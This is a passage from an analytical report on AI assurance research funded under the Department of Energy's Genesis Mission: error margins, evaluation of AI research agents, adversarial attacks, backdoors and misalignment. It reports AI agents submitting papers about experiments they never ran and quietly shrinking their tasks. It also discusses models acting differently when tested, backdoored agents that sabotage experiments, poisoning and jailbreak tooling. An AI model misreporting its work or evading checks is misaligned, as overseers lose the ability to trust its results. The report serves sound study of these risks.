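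GATEKEEPER, which Stephanie Schuckers leads at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, is about "AI-Mediated Cybersecure Air-Gapped Enclaves". An air-gapped enclave is a group of computers with no connection to outside networks. The project seems to use AI to protect the enclave, whereas assurance research studies whether people can rely on the AI itself. The project would count as assurance research if the team also studied how an attacker could fool the AI.

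The title of Hamid Pouya's GRID OPS AI project at Oklahoma State University contains both "robust" and "safe AI", so a keyword search would find it. But the project does not count, because its main purpose is to run the power grid. The same reasoning excludes a University of Texas project on safe robot arms and an Auburn University project on interpretable predictions of metal fatigue.

A looser rule would count every project whose title describes its AI as safe, secure, verifiable, traceable, interpretable or able to estimate its own uncertainty. About two dozen projects meet it, or 9 percent of the July selections, compared with 4 percent under the strict rule.

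Even under the looser rule, no project counts as research on misuse or misalignment. The closest to misuse is probably Lawrence Berkeley's HERALD, which would use AI agents to review old documents for export-controlled information, but the danger it addresses comes from the documents' contents, not from the AI. Daniel O'Malley's project at Los Alamos would use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to teach AI to write scientific code. His team may well have to stop the model from gaming its reward, but the title does not suggest that the project studies this problem.

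The Department selected about as many projects on attacks as would be expected for an average subject. It selected an average of 2.8 projects per focus area, so three focus areas would typically produce eight or nine, and eight of the ten assurance projects are about attacks. There is no sign that the Department was reluctant to fund cybersecurity research once it had asked for it. The lack of projects on misuse and misalignment is probably due more to the list of focus areas than to the reviewers.

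National laboratories lead only one of the ten projects, compared with 31 percent of all the July selections. With so few projects, the difference could easily be chance. Laboratories may also be partners in some of the other nine, because each team needed members from at least two of three groups: laboratories, companies, and universities or nonprofits.

The project titles are good evidence that few teams chose assurance as their main subject, but they reveal little about how much checking goes on inside the other projects. Idaho National Laboratory's project, for example, is titled only "Prometheus". A team building a fusion model may spend a third of its time checking the model's predictions without mentioning this in its title, while a team with "trust" in its title may mostly write software. The titles also don't show a project's focus area, cost or phase.

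The October awards mostly follow the same pattern. At least nine of the 12 Phase II projects are scientific applications, such as a virtual copy of a fusion machine, a database of RNA structures, a system for running particle accelerators and error correction for quantum computers.

The December 2025 awards are harder to classify because the Department of Energy announced them in groups. AmSC is infrastructure, and the 14 robotics projects are about automation. The Department expected the 37 foundational awards to produce AI that is "robust, reliable, and rigorously validated", a goal about limiting error, but most of their work seems to be preparing data and building models. For example, Argonne National Laboratory's awards include one on modeling radiation damage in fusion materials, and Berkeley Lab's include "AI Universe", a data-curation project in its Physics Division. Only ModCon is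 known to have teams for evaluation and for AI security and safety.

### What the assurance awards cost

The ten assurance projects cost $5.0 million to $7.5 million if all are Phase I awards, which is very likely because the Department has made so few large awards. Of this, $4 million to $6 million is for work on attacks and $1.0 million to $1.5 million is for work on error. The total is 1.7 to 2.6 percent of the $293.76 million call and about 1.5 percent of the $361 million to $431 million that all the awards seem to cost.

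These shares depend heavily on a few large awards. The table shows how they would change if the Department gave one Phase II award to an assurance project, and what they would be under the looser rule.

| Projects included | Cost | Share of the $293.76 million call |
|---|---|---|
| The ten assurance projects | $5.0–7.5 million | 1.7–2.6% |
| The ten, plus one Phase II award | $11.0–22.5 million | 3.7–7.7% |
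| About 24 projects under the looser rule | $12–18 million | 4.1–6.1% |

One more award as large as October's average would roughly triple the total. The looser rule overstates the spending because it counts the whole budget of projects in which assurance is only one feature.

If Strategic Partnerships is right that ModCon received $30 million in December, a quarter of that would give ModCon's evaluation and safety teams as much money as all ten projects combined. The Department has not said how ModCon divides its money among its teams.

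The ten projects also have only nine months of Phase I funding, which will run out in the spring of 2027 unless the Department moves a team up to Phase II. Under the original call, Phase II applications were due on December 17, 2026, and the Department expected to choose "only a small fraction" of the Phase I teams. If it chose one team in ten at random, there would be about a 35 percent chance that none of the ten assurance projects would continue.

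## Research on whether scientific AI gives correct answers

The national laboratories have checked computer simulations for decades, so they were better prepared for wrong answers from AI than for any other kind of AI failure. Their methods can give reliable error margins when a model is used on the same kind of question it was tested on. The margins become much less reliable when an AI agent searches for designs unlike anything in the test data, which is a large part of what the Department of Energy wants agents to do.

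### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Suppose a laboratory has a physics simulation of how steel swells under radiation. Each run takes two days on a supercomputer, so scientists train an AI model, called a surrogate, on a few thousand past runs to imitate the simulation. The surrogate answers in a hundredth of a second, so the hypothetical materials agent could use it to screen a million alloys in an afternoon.

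Verification means checking that the simulation solves its equations accurately and that the surrogate reproduces the simulation. If the simulation predicts that an alloy will swell by 1.0 percent and the surrogate predicts 1.1 percent, the surrogate is a good copy.

Validation compares the prediction with reality. If a real sample of the alloy swells by 3 percent in a test reactor, both the simulation and the surrogate are wrong, perhaps because the equations leave out gas bubbles that form in the metal. A surrogate that matched the simulation more closely would not help, because it would reproduce the error.

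Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction may be, which matters most for alloys that nobody has irradiated. The estimate has to allow for errors in the surrogate model, the equations and the measurements. Engineers abbreviate verification, validation and uncertainty quantification as VVUQ.

Validation requires more than a low average error. NSF NCAR, a federally funded center for atmospheric research, warns that an AI weather model can score well on average while breaking physical laws, producing unrealistically smooth forecasts or doing badly in extreme weather. Likewise, a surrogate could be accurate for a thousand steels that hardly swell but useless for the ten near the threshold where swelling rises sharply.

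The laboratories are good at verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) because they have long had to vouch for things they could not fully test. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. For the next three decades, the weapons laboratories judged every year whether the country's warheads would work by comparing simulations with records of past explosions and with experiments on parts of the problem. Scientists who study reactor accidents have a similar difficulty, since they do not melt down power plants to check their predictions.

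This experience applies only partly to AI. A weapons simulation contains equations that hold, at least roughly, under untested conditions. A neural network may contain no such equations, so its accuracy on past cases is weaker evidence that it will be accurate on new ones.

### An error margin with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction is a way of putting an error margin on the predictions of almost any model, however the model works inside. The scientists set aside 99 alloys whose swelling they have measured and which the surrogate did not see in training. These are the calibration cases. Then they take the following steps:

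1. Have the surrogate predict the swelling of each of the 99 alloys, and record how far off it is.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 0.4 percentage points.
3. For each new alloy, report the surrogate's prediction plus or minus 0.4 points.

If the surrogate predicts 1.0 percent for a new alloy, the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. An interval made this way contains the true value at least 90 percent of the time, provided the new alloy comes from the same population as the calibration cases. Under that condition, when the new alloy's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true value lies inside the interval. In general, for n calibration cases and an acceptable miss rate of α, the scientists take the kth smallest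 error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate, although its intervals will then be wide. But the method needs enough calibration cases. With only eight, a 90 percent interval would depend on the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so no finite interval is possible. Coverage of 99 percent, which a nuclear regulator might prefer, requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the margin is as wide as the largest error among them.

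The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 90 percent of alloys are ordinary and their intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time, while 10 percent are unusual and their intervals contain it 45 percent of the time. Overall coverage is still 90 percent, but the people who build reactors may care mostly about the unusual alloys.

One of the two ways an AI agent can break the guarantee is by proposing alloys from a different population than the calibration cases. If those cases all come from below the radiation dose at which swelling begins to increase rapidly, and the agent proposes an alloy for use above it, the true swelling might be 6 percent when the interval ends at 1.4 percent. Scientists couldn't detect the error from the interval, because its margin would still be 0.4 percentage points.

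The other problem can occur even when every candidate comes from the right population. Suppose the agent screens 1,000 alloys using 90 percent intervals. About 100 alloys will lie outside their intervals. The agent then picks the 20 with the lowest predicted swelling. Alloys whose swelling the surrogate underestimates are more likely to be picked, so the 20 may include far more than the two misses that a 90 percent rate would imply. The method limits the total number of misses, but not how many are among the selected alloys.

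The obvious remedy is to measure some of the agent's choices and use the errors for calibration. A project at Lawrence Berkeley would make this fairly easy. According to Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission Projects*, a team of AI agents will propose materials, test them in the robotic A-Lab and learn from each round, which could speed up the reasoning 100-fold. The remedy works for properties that a robot can measure in hours, but not for the effects of forty years in a reactor.

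Another approach is to check whether new data still resemble the old. ModCon (2026) has built software called APEIRON that monitors the predictions of scientific models, detects drift and triggers further training. The old error margin does not apply to the retrained model, so scientists have to recompute it after each update, using cases that the new model has not seen.

### What the Department asked for

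The Department of Energy included correctness work in its 2026 call because, it says, existing commercial AI coding tools lack the trustworthiness and scientific understanding that its simulations need, and cannot produce verified, reproducible results with known uncertainty. The department eventually wants an autonomous platform that writes, ports and tunes scientific software. Focus area 18.E covers tools for making such software reliable, including reproducibility, guarantees of numerical correctness, tracking of where results came from, and estimates of uncertainty that help people decide which risks to take.

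Most of 18.E is verification, which checks whether code solves its equations correctly. For example, a tool might show that AI-written code solves the equations for heat flow in a reactor to six decimal places. That would be valuable because a small coding mistake can spoil years of simulations, but it would not show that those equations were the right ones for the reactor.

The phrase "provably-enhanced capabilities" in focus area 19.A, on mathematical reasoning, does not specify what a team would have to prove. Software can check a single derivation line by line, and a derivation that passes is correct whichever model wrote it. Proving anything about how often a model's future derivations will be correct is far harder. Building a checker into a model would contribute directly to assurance, and much more than only improving the model's scores would.

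Focus area 16.C is the only one of the three that is mainly about uncertainty. In one of the Department's examples, electric utilities want to train a shared model without revealing their customers' data. They can add random noise to hide individual records, but the noise makes the model's predictions less certain, and the Department wants to know how much less. This is a good question for an assurance program because the research may show that a popular method makes AI worse.

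The nuclear energy office has the most demanding standards. It wants AI to cut development schedules at least in half and operating costs by more than half, while teams keep to rigorous standards in four areas:

- traceability, so that an engineer can follow a number in a safety document back to the calculation or measurement behind it;
- verification and validation;
- configuration control, which means recording which versions of the model, data and design produced each result;
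- human oversight.

Each team must also include a nuclear-sector partner that can supply real operating data for validation, because without such data the team could do little more than compare models with each other.

The schedule may conflict with oversight. An AI tool that drafts a license application in a week does not shorten the time an engineer needs to check it. If the engineer's time must also be halved, the engineer could end up approving the application with little review. Traceability helps because a reviewer can trace fifty important numbers to their sources, but it does not reveal what the application left out.

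Focus area 4.D is the closest to the materials agent. It includes AI that designs radiation tests, autonomous laboratories for radioactive samples, and the use of small numbers of samples to predict how materials age. Conformal prediction and most other statistical methods are least useful for the last of these.

### Projects that deal with error

Idaho National Laboratory's Prometheus is the $60 million nuclear project, according to the American Nuclear Society. It will use AI to design, license, build and operate reactors, with people in the loop. Texas A&M leads a smaller project called SHIELD, which Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Research Projects* lists as human-in-the-loop AI for engineering and licensing advanced reactors. Checking the AI is only part of the work in both projects.

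Sandia's Agent Bayes will help scientists design experiments, compare models and test theories against evidence, according to the laboratory's *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*. Bayesian reasoning assigns a probability to each theory and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose two theories of why a steel swells start out equally likely, and an experiment gives a result eight times as probable under the first as under the second. The first theory's probability then rises from 50 to about 89 percent.

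The arithmetic is easy, but setting up the problem usually takes a subject expert and a statistician working together. Tommie Catanach, who leads the project, says in *Inside the Genesis Mission's first cohort* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) that she wants to automate much of the statistician's part. This could help many scientists who now report no uncertainty, but it could also produce convincing but wrong answers. If both theories of swelling are wrong, the calculation will still favor one of them at 89 percent, and a good statistician is most likely to ask whether there is a third theory.

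To win a Phase II award, the team must show that Agent Bayes does better than a simple AI version of the same tool or the default settings of existing statistical software. Catanach said this will be hard in nine months, since she is used to three-year projects. The comparison also leaves out calibration, which is important for assurance. About nine in ten of the claims to which Agent Bayes assigns a probability of 90 percent should turn out to be true, but an agent could easily beat simple AI without meeting that standard.

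CASCADE, at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, deals with a narrower source of error, the detail lost when scientists compress the large amounts of data that supercomputers produce. UNC Charlotte (2026) describes software that will automatically check when compressed data are safe for an AI model to use, and attach a confidence level and an explanation that people can audit. For the swelling surrogate, this would mean finding out how much a prediction changes if compression has shifted every recorded temperature by up to a tenth of a degree. Even if CASCADE showed that compression did no harm, the surrogate could still be wrong for other reasons, so the university goes too far in expecting scientists to be able to "fully trust" the results.

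Brookhaven National Laboratory contributes to a Johns Hopkins-led project on verified physics code, according to the lab's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026). The project's title describes combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate formulas and logical rules exactly. This combination is appealing because the neural network can make mistakes as long as the symbolic part catches them.

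### Testing AI as a research assistant

A surrogate answers one kind of question, so scientists can compare its answers with measurements. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents, may have to read papers, form a hypothesis, write code and report the results. Argonne developed a method that combines four techniques for testing such models. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as of February 2025.

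| Technique | What happens | What it is best at showing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The model picks an answer and software scores it | Breadth of knowledge |
| Open-response problems | The model writes code or an explanation for a problem with a known solution | Depth of knowledge and reasoning |
| Lab-style experiments | An expert works with the model on a research problem for perhaps 4 to 12 hours, guided by a proctor | Detailed strengths and weaknesses |
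| Field-style experiments | Software analyzes thousands of exchanges from researchers' everyday work | Trends across many users and subjects |

The multiple-choice results show that even the simplest kind of test is hard to build. A language model wrote 4,425 astronomy questions from 885 review articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, answered 85 percent correctly, and GPT-4o answered 80 percent. A language model also wrote 752 climate science questions, some of them near-duplicates, and GPT-4o answered 87 percent correctly. All these models are now long out of date.

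Argonne then asked 140 experts to help write and review harder questions in five fields. Reviewers had assessed only 317 of the 980 questions and accepted 254, or 80 percent of those assessed. Cappello and colleagues report an acceptance rate of about 25 percent, which is roughly 254 out of all 980 questions, and take it as a sign that good questions are difficult to write.

On the accepted questions, the small model Llama 3 8B scored 20 percent, the same as guessing among five options. The much larger Llama 3 70B scored 26 percent, compared with 49 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Cappello and colleagues conclude that their test is harder than GPQA. It may be, but the experts could test their questions on small models like Llama 3 before submitting them, to make sure they weren't too easy. This would lower Llama's scores even if the questions were easy for other models.

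The paper also cites Llama 3 8B's results as support for the experts' difficulty ratings. The model scored 22 percent on the easy questions and 14 percent on the hard ones, but with only 81 easy and 57 hard questions, the gap could easily be due to chance. Scores from a model that is mostly guessing are also weak evidence of which questions are hard.

The lab-style and field-style experiments are more promising than multiple-choice tests, because research questions rarely come with a list of possible answers. But the experiments take more work. A lab-style experiment occupies both an expert and a proctor for hours, and by the time a laboratory has run enough of them, the developer may have replaced the model.

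*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to bring in expert judgment with less effort. The university-led team worked with ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of the national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nobody knew the answers yet, but the scientists could write down what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. In one, the AI agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

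Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit. They had the original paper, code and data, internet access and a full list of the conditions. A submission had to meet every condition for integrity, completeness and scientific success, and none of the 135 did. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the submitted paper described work the agent had not done, did not match the code, or gave numbers that conflicted with the agent's own records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. Only two other agents passed it on any paper.

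The 114 failed papers may include some with only small discrepancies, because breaking a single integrity condition was enough to fail. GPT-6 Astra, the model that performed best, was also the grader, and an AI judge may give higher scores to work that resembles its own. But this bias could not plausibly explain why most of the other agents failed every time.

Some of the failures may be plain error, such as when an agent changes its code late and forgets to update the paper. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for a paper that reports an experiment the agent never ran. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work leniently and reduced the scope of their tasks without saying so. These habits resemble what one would expect of an agent that had learned to produce papers that look finished.

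*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests of automated research, describes a suite that includes a control agent called Faker, which runs no experiments. Faker completed no tasks but still earned partial credit for individual steps. A laboratory that looked only at average step scores could therefore conclude that an agent like Faker does research moderately well.

### What ModCon and the Consortium are building

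Several people who worked on EAIRA now work on evaluation for the Genesis Mission. Franck Cappello co-leads ModCon's team on best practices, and Neil Getty and Angel Yanguas-Gil belong to its evaluation team. In April 2026 the evaluation team was developing software to run a scientific model through a set of tests, log strange answers and violations of physical constraints, and pass the results to experts for review.

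ModCon's safety team was building a more automated system. One AI agent reads a model's code, weights and sample outputs and writes a file on the model. Other agents then estimate the model's uncertainty, help explain its outputs and look for weaknesses an attacker could use. The scientists who built the model get a report with suggested changes. This could make basic checks routine for teams that would otherwise skip them. However, a language model writes the file, so an error in the file could mislead every agent that uses it.

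ModCon was also preparing a public-style ranking of models on scientific tasks and had assembled more than 330 "cards" describing the abilities and limits of particular models and agents. The ranking uses tasks with a reference solution, which makes scoring objective but excludes the kind of open question that Lee and colleagues studied.

When the Genesis Mission Consortium launched in early 2026, FedScoop reported that its working groups would cover model validation and reliability, among other subjects. The Department of Energy's page about the Mission lists the validation group but no benchmark, standard or report from it, though the group may have produced work that isn't listed there.

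The Department of Energy describes the Genesis Mission's working groups as "member-driven", so it will matter who joins them. The Mission's partners include Google, OpenAI and xAI. Companies know their own models best, but they also have an interest in tests that those models pass.

### Models that answer correctly only when tested

A model can pass every test and then do worse in real work, often because the test cases resemble the training data more than the real cases do. It could also happen because the model has learned to recognize tests and behaves differently in them. This is unlikely for the swelling surrogate, which receives only a few numbers about each alloy. A language-model agent, however, reads instructions, file names and dates, any of which might reveal that it is being tested.

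There are good reasons to think the laboratories' work would catch such an agent, because many of their checks examine the answer itself rather than the model's past record. Proof-checking software rejects a bad proof regardless of why the model wrote it, and a robotic laboratory measures how an alloy actually behaves. Argonne's field-style experiments study ordinary work, so the agent has no separate test to recognize.

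Scientists can also recheck a random sample of an agent's real answers. Suppose ten of its 1,000 answers are badly wrong. Rechecking 5 percent of the answers gives about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, and rechecking 20 percent gives about an 89 percent chance. An agent can't avoid this check by behaving well during tests, because the scientists choose the sample after it has answered.

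One objection to verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) is that it treats errors as accidental. Conformal prediction, for example, assumes that an error is just as likely in the calibration cases as in use. If an AI agent is careful only during calibration, its errors there will be small, so the prediction intervals will be too narrow and the guarantee won't hold. Agents can also easily recognize multiple-choice questions and public rankings as tests. An agent might also give its wrong answers on questions that nobody can check for years.

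*Into the Unknown* gives some support to both sides. The agents knew the integrity rules in advance and broke them anyway, and comparing their papers with their records exposed the violations. This suggests that such comparisons are useful. But the agents hardly tried to hide what they had done, and the experiment provides little evidence about an agent that misreports only what its records would not reveal.

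The laboratories would probably catch a model that treats tests differently from real work if measurements are quick and scientists recheck a random share of its real work. They probably would not catch it if the model were predicting how a steel will hold up over forty years in a reactor. Even if they did find a wrong answer, it would look like any other error, and they would naturally widen the margin or retrain the model. Neither step would show whether the model had been treating tests differently.

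## Research on protecting scientific AI from attack

An attacker can make a scientific model fail in the cases that ordinary tests leave out. The Department of Energy funds research on this under topic 20 of the 2026 call, and Oak Ridge has had a center for it since 2023. Most of the work protects models from outsiders and would do little about a model that pursued unintended aims. The main exception is research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model.

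### Evasion, data poisoning and backdoors

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data a model receives but not the model itself. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested such attacks on four AI models of a heat exchanger similar to those in advanced reactor designs. Each model took 102 numbers, including the fluid's temperature at the inlet and the heat at 100 points along the wall, and predicted pressure and flow throughout the channel. On ordinary test cases, the models were off by only about 1.5 percent.

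The attack program tried many small changes to the inputs, combined the most damaging ones and repeated the process, without looking inside the model. Every changed value stayed within physically plausible limits. Changing one input pushed the error above 20 percent in 52 to 71 percent of test cases, depending on the model. Changing three pushed the weakest model's error above 40 percent in 78 percent of cases. Random changes of the same size almost never worked, so testing the models with noisy data would not have revealed the weakness.

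Roy and colleagues say that changing fewer than 1 percent of the inputs raised errors to between 37 and 63 percent. This slightly overstates the result, because changing a single input never raised any model's error above 40 percent, and higher errors required changing at least two of the 102 inputs, or about 2 percent. They also assume that the attacker can falsify sensor readings, which could mislead even a perfect simulation but would probably require breaking into the plant's control network first.

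*Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) avoided this last complication by comparing a neural network's output with the exact solution for the same altered inputs. The network, which Parker trained on a Los Alamos supercomputer, predicts voltages in a small test grid with 14 connection points, or buses. Parker looked for the smallest change that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage when the true voltage was well below the limit. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing one or two inputs. In one case, changing the voltage at a single bus by 4 percent of its normal value was enough. A real grid could reach such a state by accident, so this kind of search also finds ordinary errors.

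Data poisoning, such as slipping false test records into the hypothetical materials agent's database, corrupts the data a model learns from. Agents that search for their own data can also be attacked through what they find. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes an attacker who puts a corrupted copy of a public dataset online, where an AI research agent finds and uses it. The agent's analysis then supports a false conclusion, even though its training was clean and its user is honest.

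A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Attackers often create one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behavior they want. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) cites an attack that planted backdoors in language models with as few as 15 modified samples. In one scenario from *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026), a model that runs a robotic laboratory sabotages experiments when it encounters a specific chemical identifier. Testing the model on ten thousand other chemicals would not reveal the backdoor.

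Unlike ordinary computer intrusion, poisoning can work without anyone using a stolen password or a software flaw to break into a machine. The agent downloads the corrupted dataset itself, so the access logs look normal. A laboratory can change a stolen password in a minute, but after it finds poisoned data, it may still have to retrain the model from scratch.

### What the Department asked for

In topic 20, the Department of Energy says attackers might want to steal intellectual property, disrupt research, or manipulate results to support false conclusions. It encourages teams to include scientists from the field they want to protect. This makes sense because a metallurgist might notice that a false record implies an impossible density, but a general security tool would not.

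Focus area 20.A is for AI tools that autonomously probe scientific models for weaknesses. A tool has to test a model against a range of attacks, such as evasion, poisoning and backdoors, and then generate ways to make the model more robust. Teams must use benchmarks to show that their tools work. Benchmarks make the results comparable, but they mostly contain known attacks, and a capable attacker would study the defense and design a new attack.

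Focus area 20.B covers data provenance. A common way to protect a file is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a single digit. A matching fingerprint shows that a radiation test record hasn't changed since the laboratory stored it, but not that the measurement was accurate. The Department therefore also wanted tools that look for signs of poisoning in the data itself and are fast enough for supercomputers. These tools have to check both a model's training data and the data it receives in use, so they could help against the corrupted public datasets described in *Distributed Denial of Science*.

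Under 20.C, teams build systems that monitor a model during training or use, detect an attack and limit the damage immediately. The systems must be able to detect attempts to lower accuracy, insert a backdoor or make results support an incorrect scientific conclusion. The last kind is especially hard to detect because a manipulated result can look like a surprising discovery.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a monitor checks a million predictions a day, of which ten are attacks. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so scientists would soon start ignoring the monitor.

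Topic 20 is about protecting AI, whereas some other security work under the Genesis Mission would use AI to protect infrastructure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to develop AI agents that detect and respond to cyberattacks on power grids and water systems, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The two kinds of work are connected, since an attacker who could fool the agents might get past them.

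### What robustness costs in accuracy

Developers usually harden a model through adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it the right answers anyway. The model learns to ignore small details that an attacker could change, but some of those details are useful, so the model often becomes less accurate on ordinary data. The Department requires teams under 20.A to measure this trade-off.

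*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Lawrence Livermore researchers, reports results for AI models that answer questions about images. The models had to identify 200 images, choosing from 30 possible answers each time. The table shows the percentage they got right.

| Model | Adversarial training | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 | 38.0 |
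| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0 | 62.0 |

The heavily hardened model was 7.5 points less accurate than the unhardened one on ordinary images and 24 points more accurate on attacked ones. It would give more right answers overall only if more than about a quarter of all images were attacked. In a real laboratory, attacks would be much rarer. If 1 percent of images were attacked, hardening would cause about 31 extra mistakes on ordinary images for each successful attack it prevented. That could be worthwhile for a reactor, where one successful attack might cause a disaster, but probably not for a model that only picks alloys for further testing.

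These figures are rough because the 7.5-point loss amounts to 15 images and the models' training differed in more than the amount of hardening. The attacks were also designed for other models. Attacks tailored to LLaVA would probably do more damage, which would make hardening more worthwhile.

McDonald and colleagues also tested whether models resist attacks better when they reason step by step before answering. Step-by-step reasoning raised the heavily hardened model's score on attacked images from 62 to 73 percent. The unhardened model improved only from 38 to 44.5 percent, which was not statistically significant by their standard. A laboratory therefore probably can't substitute step-by-step reasoning for adversarial training. Even so, they do not recommend hardening every model, and suggest it mainly for security applications. Livermore's discretionary research fund supported the work.

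The accuracy a model loses when it is made robust to attack varies by task. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of image classifiers, the most robust models were 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate than the median ordinary model. But a model that judges whether a power grid's voltage is stable lost no more than 5 percent of its accuracy, according to *QSTAformer* (2025). Teams working on fusion or materials will probably have to measure the loss for their own models.

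### Projects under way

Qinghua Li leads the University of Arkansas project on power-grid models, to which Brookhaven National Laboratory contributes. The project's title and the title of 20.A both include "Adversarial Robustness and Resilience", so the team will probably build a tool that finds and repairs weaknesses automatically. Parker's experiments show promise, but his two kinds of search took an average of 14 and 92 seconds per search on a grid with 14 buses, and real grids have thousands of buses.

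The University of Texas at Arlington's project is closer to 20.C. Particle accelerators and X-ray sources at many of the Department's facilities run on EPICS, open-source software that monitors and controls their instruments. AI models increasingly advise on those controls in real time. Habeeb Olufowobi's team will build a "trust layer" that monitors an AI model, scores the risk of each output and blocks suspicious outputs before they affect the experiment, according to *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative* (Lopez, 2026). Three other universities and Los Alamos are partners.

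Olufowobi's approach should be useful beyond cyberattacks. If a model issues a command that would steer an accelerator's beam into a wall, the trust layer should block it whether the cause is a hacker, a broken sensor or a badly configured model. But the layer has to detect that the output is wrong, and an attacker who knows how it scores risk could aim for outputs that fall just below the threshold. The layer also has to work fast, because a warning is of little use after the beam has moved.

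### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) two years before the Genesis Mission began. *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* lists the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate as partners. The center's first four subjects were cybersecurity, biometrics, the analysis of satellite images and other geographic data, and nuclear nonproliferation. Apart from nonproliferation, these subjects have little to do with the Department of Energy's own science. The laboratory does not say how much each partner pays.

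The center's work since 2025 includes two tools for attacking models. *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workbench for designing one attack at a time. For example, a user can upload a picture of a minivan, draw a mask around the bumper and adjust the attack until the model classifies the minivan as a sports car. Researchers usually report how often an attack works across thousands of images, but a real attacker may need it to work on only one. The paper demonstrates the workbench on object and face recognition but does not test whether it finds weaknesses that other tools miss. Oak Ridge's discretionary research fund paid for the work.

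The other tool, Photon, runs on the Frontier supercomputer. It starts with published attacks, refines those that work, and keeps looking for new weaknesses until the model's performance stops declining. Many attack programs run at once and share what they find. Photon can try 60,000 "jailbreak" prompts an hour, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, so Photon is also relevant to misuse.

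Oak Ridge's figures for Photon cover its speed and how fully it uses Frontier's processors, but not how many new weaknesses it found or whether developers could fix them. Sixty thousand prompts an hour is fast, but a hundred good prompts from a human expert might reveal more weaknesses than a million variations on a known trick.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that the center now also assesses hardware, data supply chains and human procedures, and tests AI for drones and other robots. This wider scope is useful for protecting an agent that controls a laboratory, where the easiest target may be a sensor or a person. Like the tools, though, the center's work mainly addresses threats from adversaries.

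### Backdoors and misalignment

One could argue that the Department already funds misalignment research under another name. A backdoored laboratory agent would pass ordinary tests because it works normally until it sees the trigger chemical, just as a deceptive agent would pass them by working normally until it concludes that nobody is checking. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues that studied deception directly, using deceptive models that activate only under specific triggers.

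Methods for finding backdoors could therefore also help detect models that learned to deceive on their own, especially methods that do not require knowing the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows 125 trillion three-fragment sequences. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) instead looks for systematic differences between backdoored and clean models, and reports three. If hidden conditions leave similar traces whether they were planted or learned, a backdoor scanner might detect both.

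The objection is that misalignment, unlike a backdoor, may arise in ordinary training without an attacker. An attacker usually picks a rare and specific trigger, and the poisoned training examples may leave recognizable traces in the model. A misaligned agent may have no such examples in its training data. It might misbehave under a condition as vague as "the scientists can't verify this result", which could apply to thousands of different situations, or under no particular condition. The hypothetical materials agent that learned to request easy tests would do so every time, so a search for a hidden trigger would find nothing.

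Misalignment detectors are also harder to test than backdoor detectors. Researchers can plant a hundred backdoors and count how many a scanner finds, but they have few confirmed cases of models that became deceptive without anyone intending it. Evidence on real attacks is limited too. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, say that much of the research on poisoning does not match the threats that matter.

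The objection is mostly right about topic 20. Neither checking where data came from nor hardening a grid model against false voltages stops an agent from gaming its score. Monitors that check a model's outputs could help, because they can block a harmful action whatever its cause. But the Department asked for monitors that detect attacks, and none of the eight projects on attacks mentions backdoors in its title.

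A team with a backdoor detector could test the argument with fairly little work. It could train several agents on a score they can game, without planting any trigger, and others on a score they can't. If the detector could tell the two groups apart, that would be a good reason to count some of this security research as work on misalignment too.

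## Research on understanding how models reach their outputs

Scientists who examine only a model's answers can miss a backdoor, or an agent that works carefully only when someone is checking. Interpretability research might catch both by studying how the model reaches its answers. The Department of Energy often asks for "explainable" or "interpretable" AI in its Genesis Mission documents, but by this it nearly always means results that a scientist or operator can follow. No focus area in the 2026 call covers the internal computations of neural networks, but Argonne researchers have published work on them, in language models rather than models of physics.

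### Three meanings of "interpretable"

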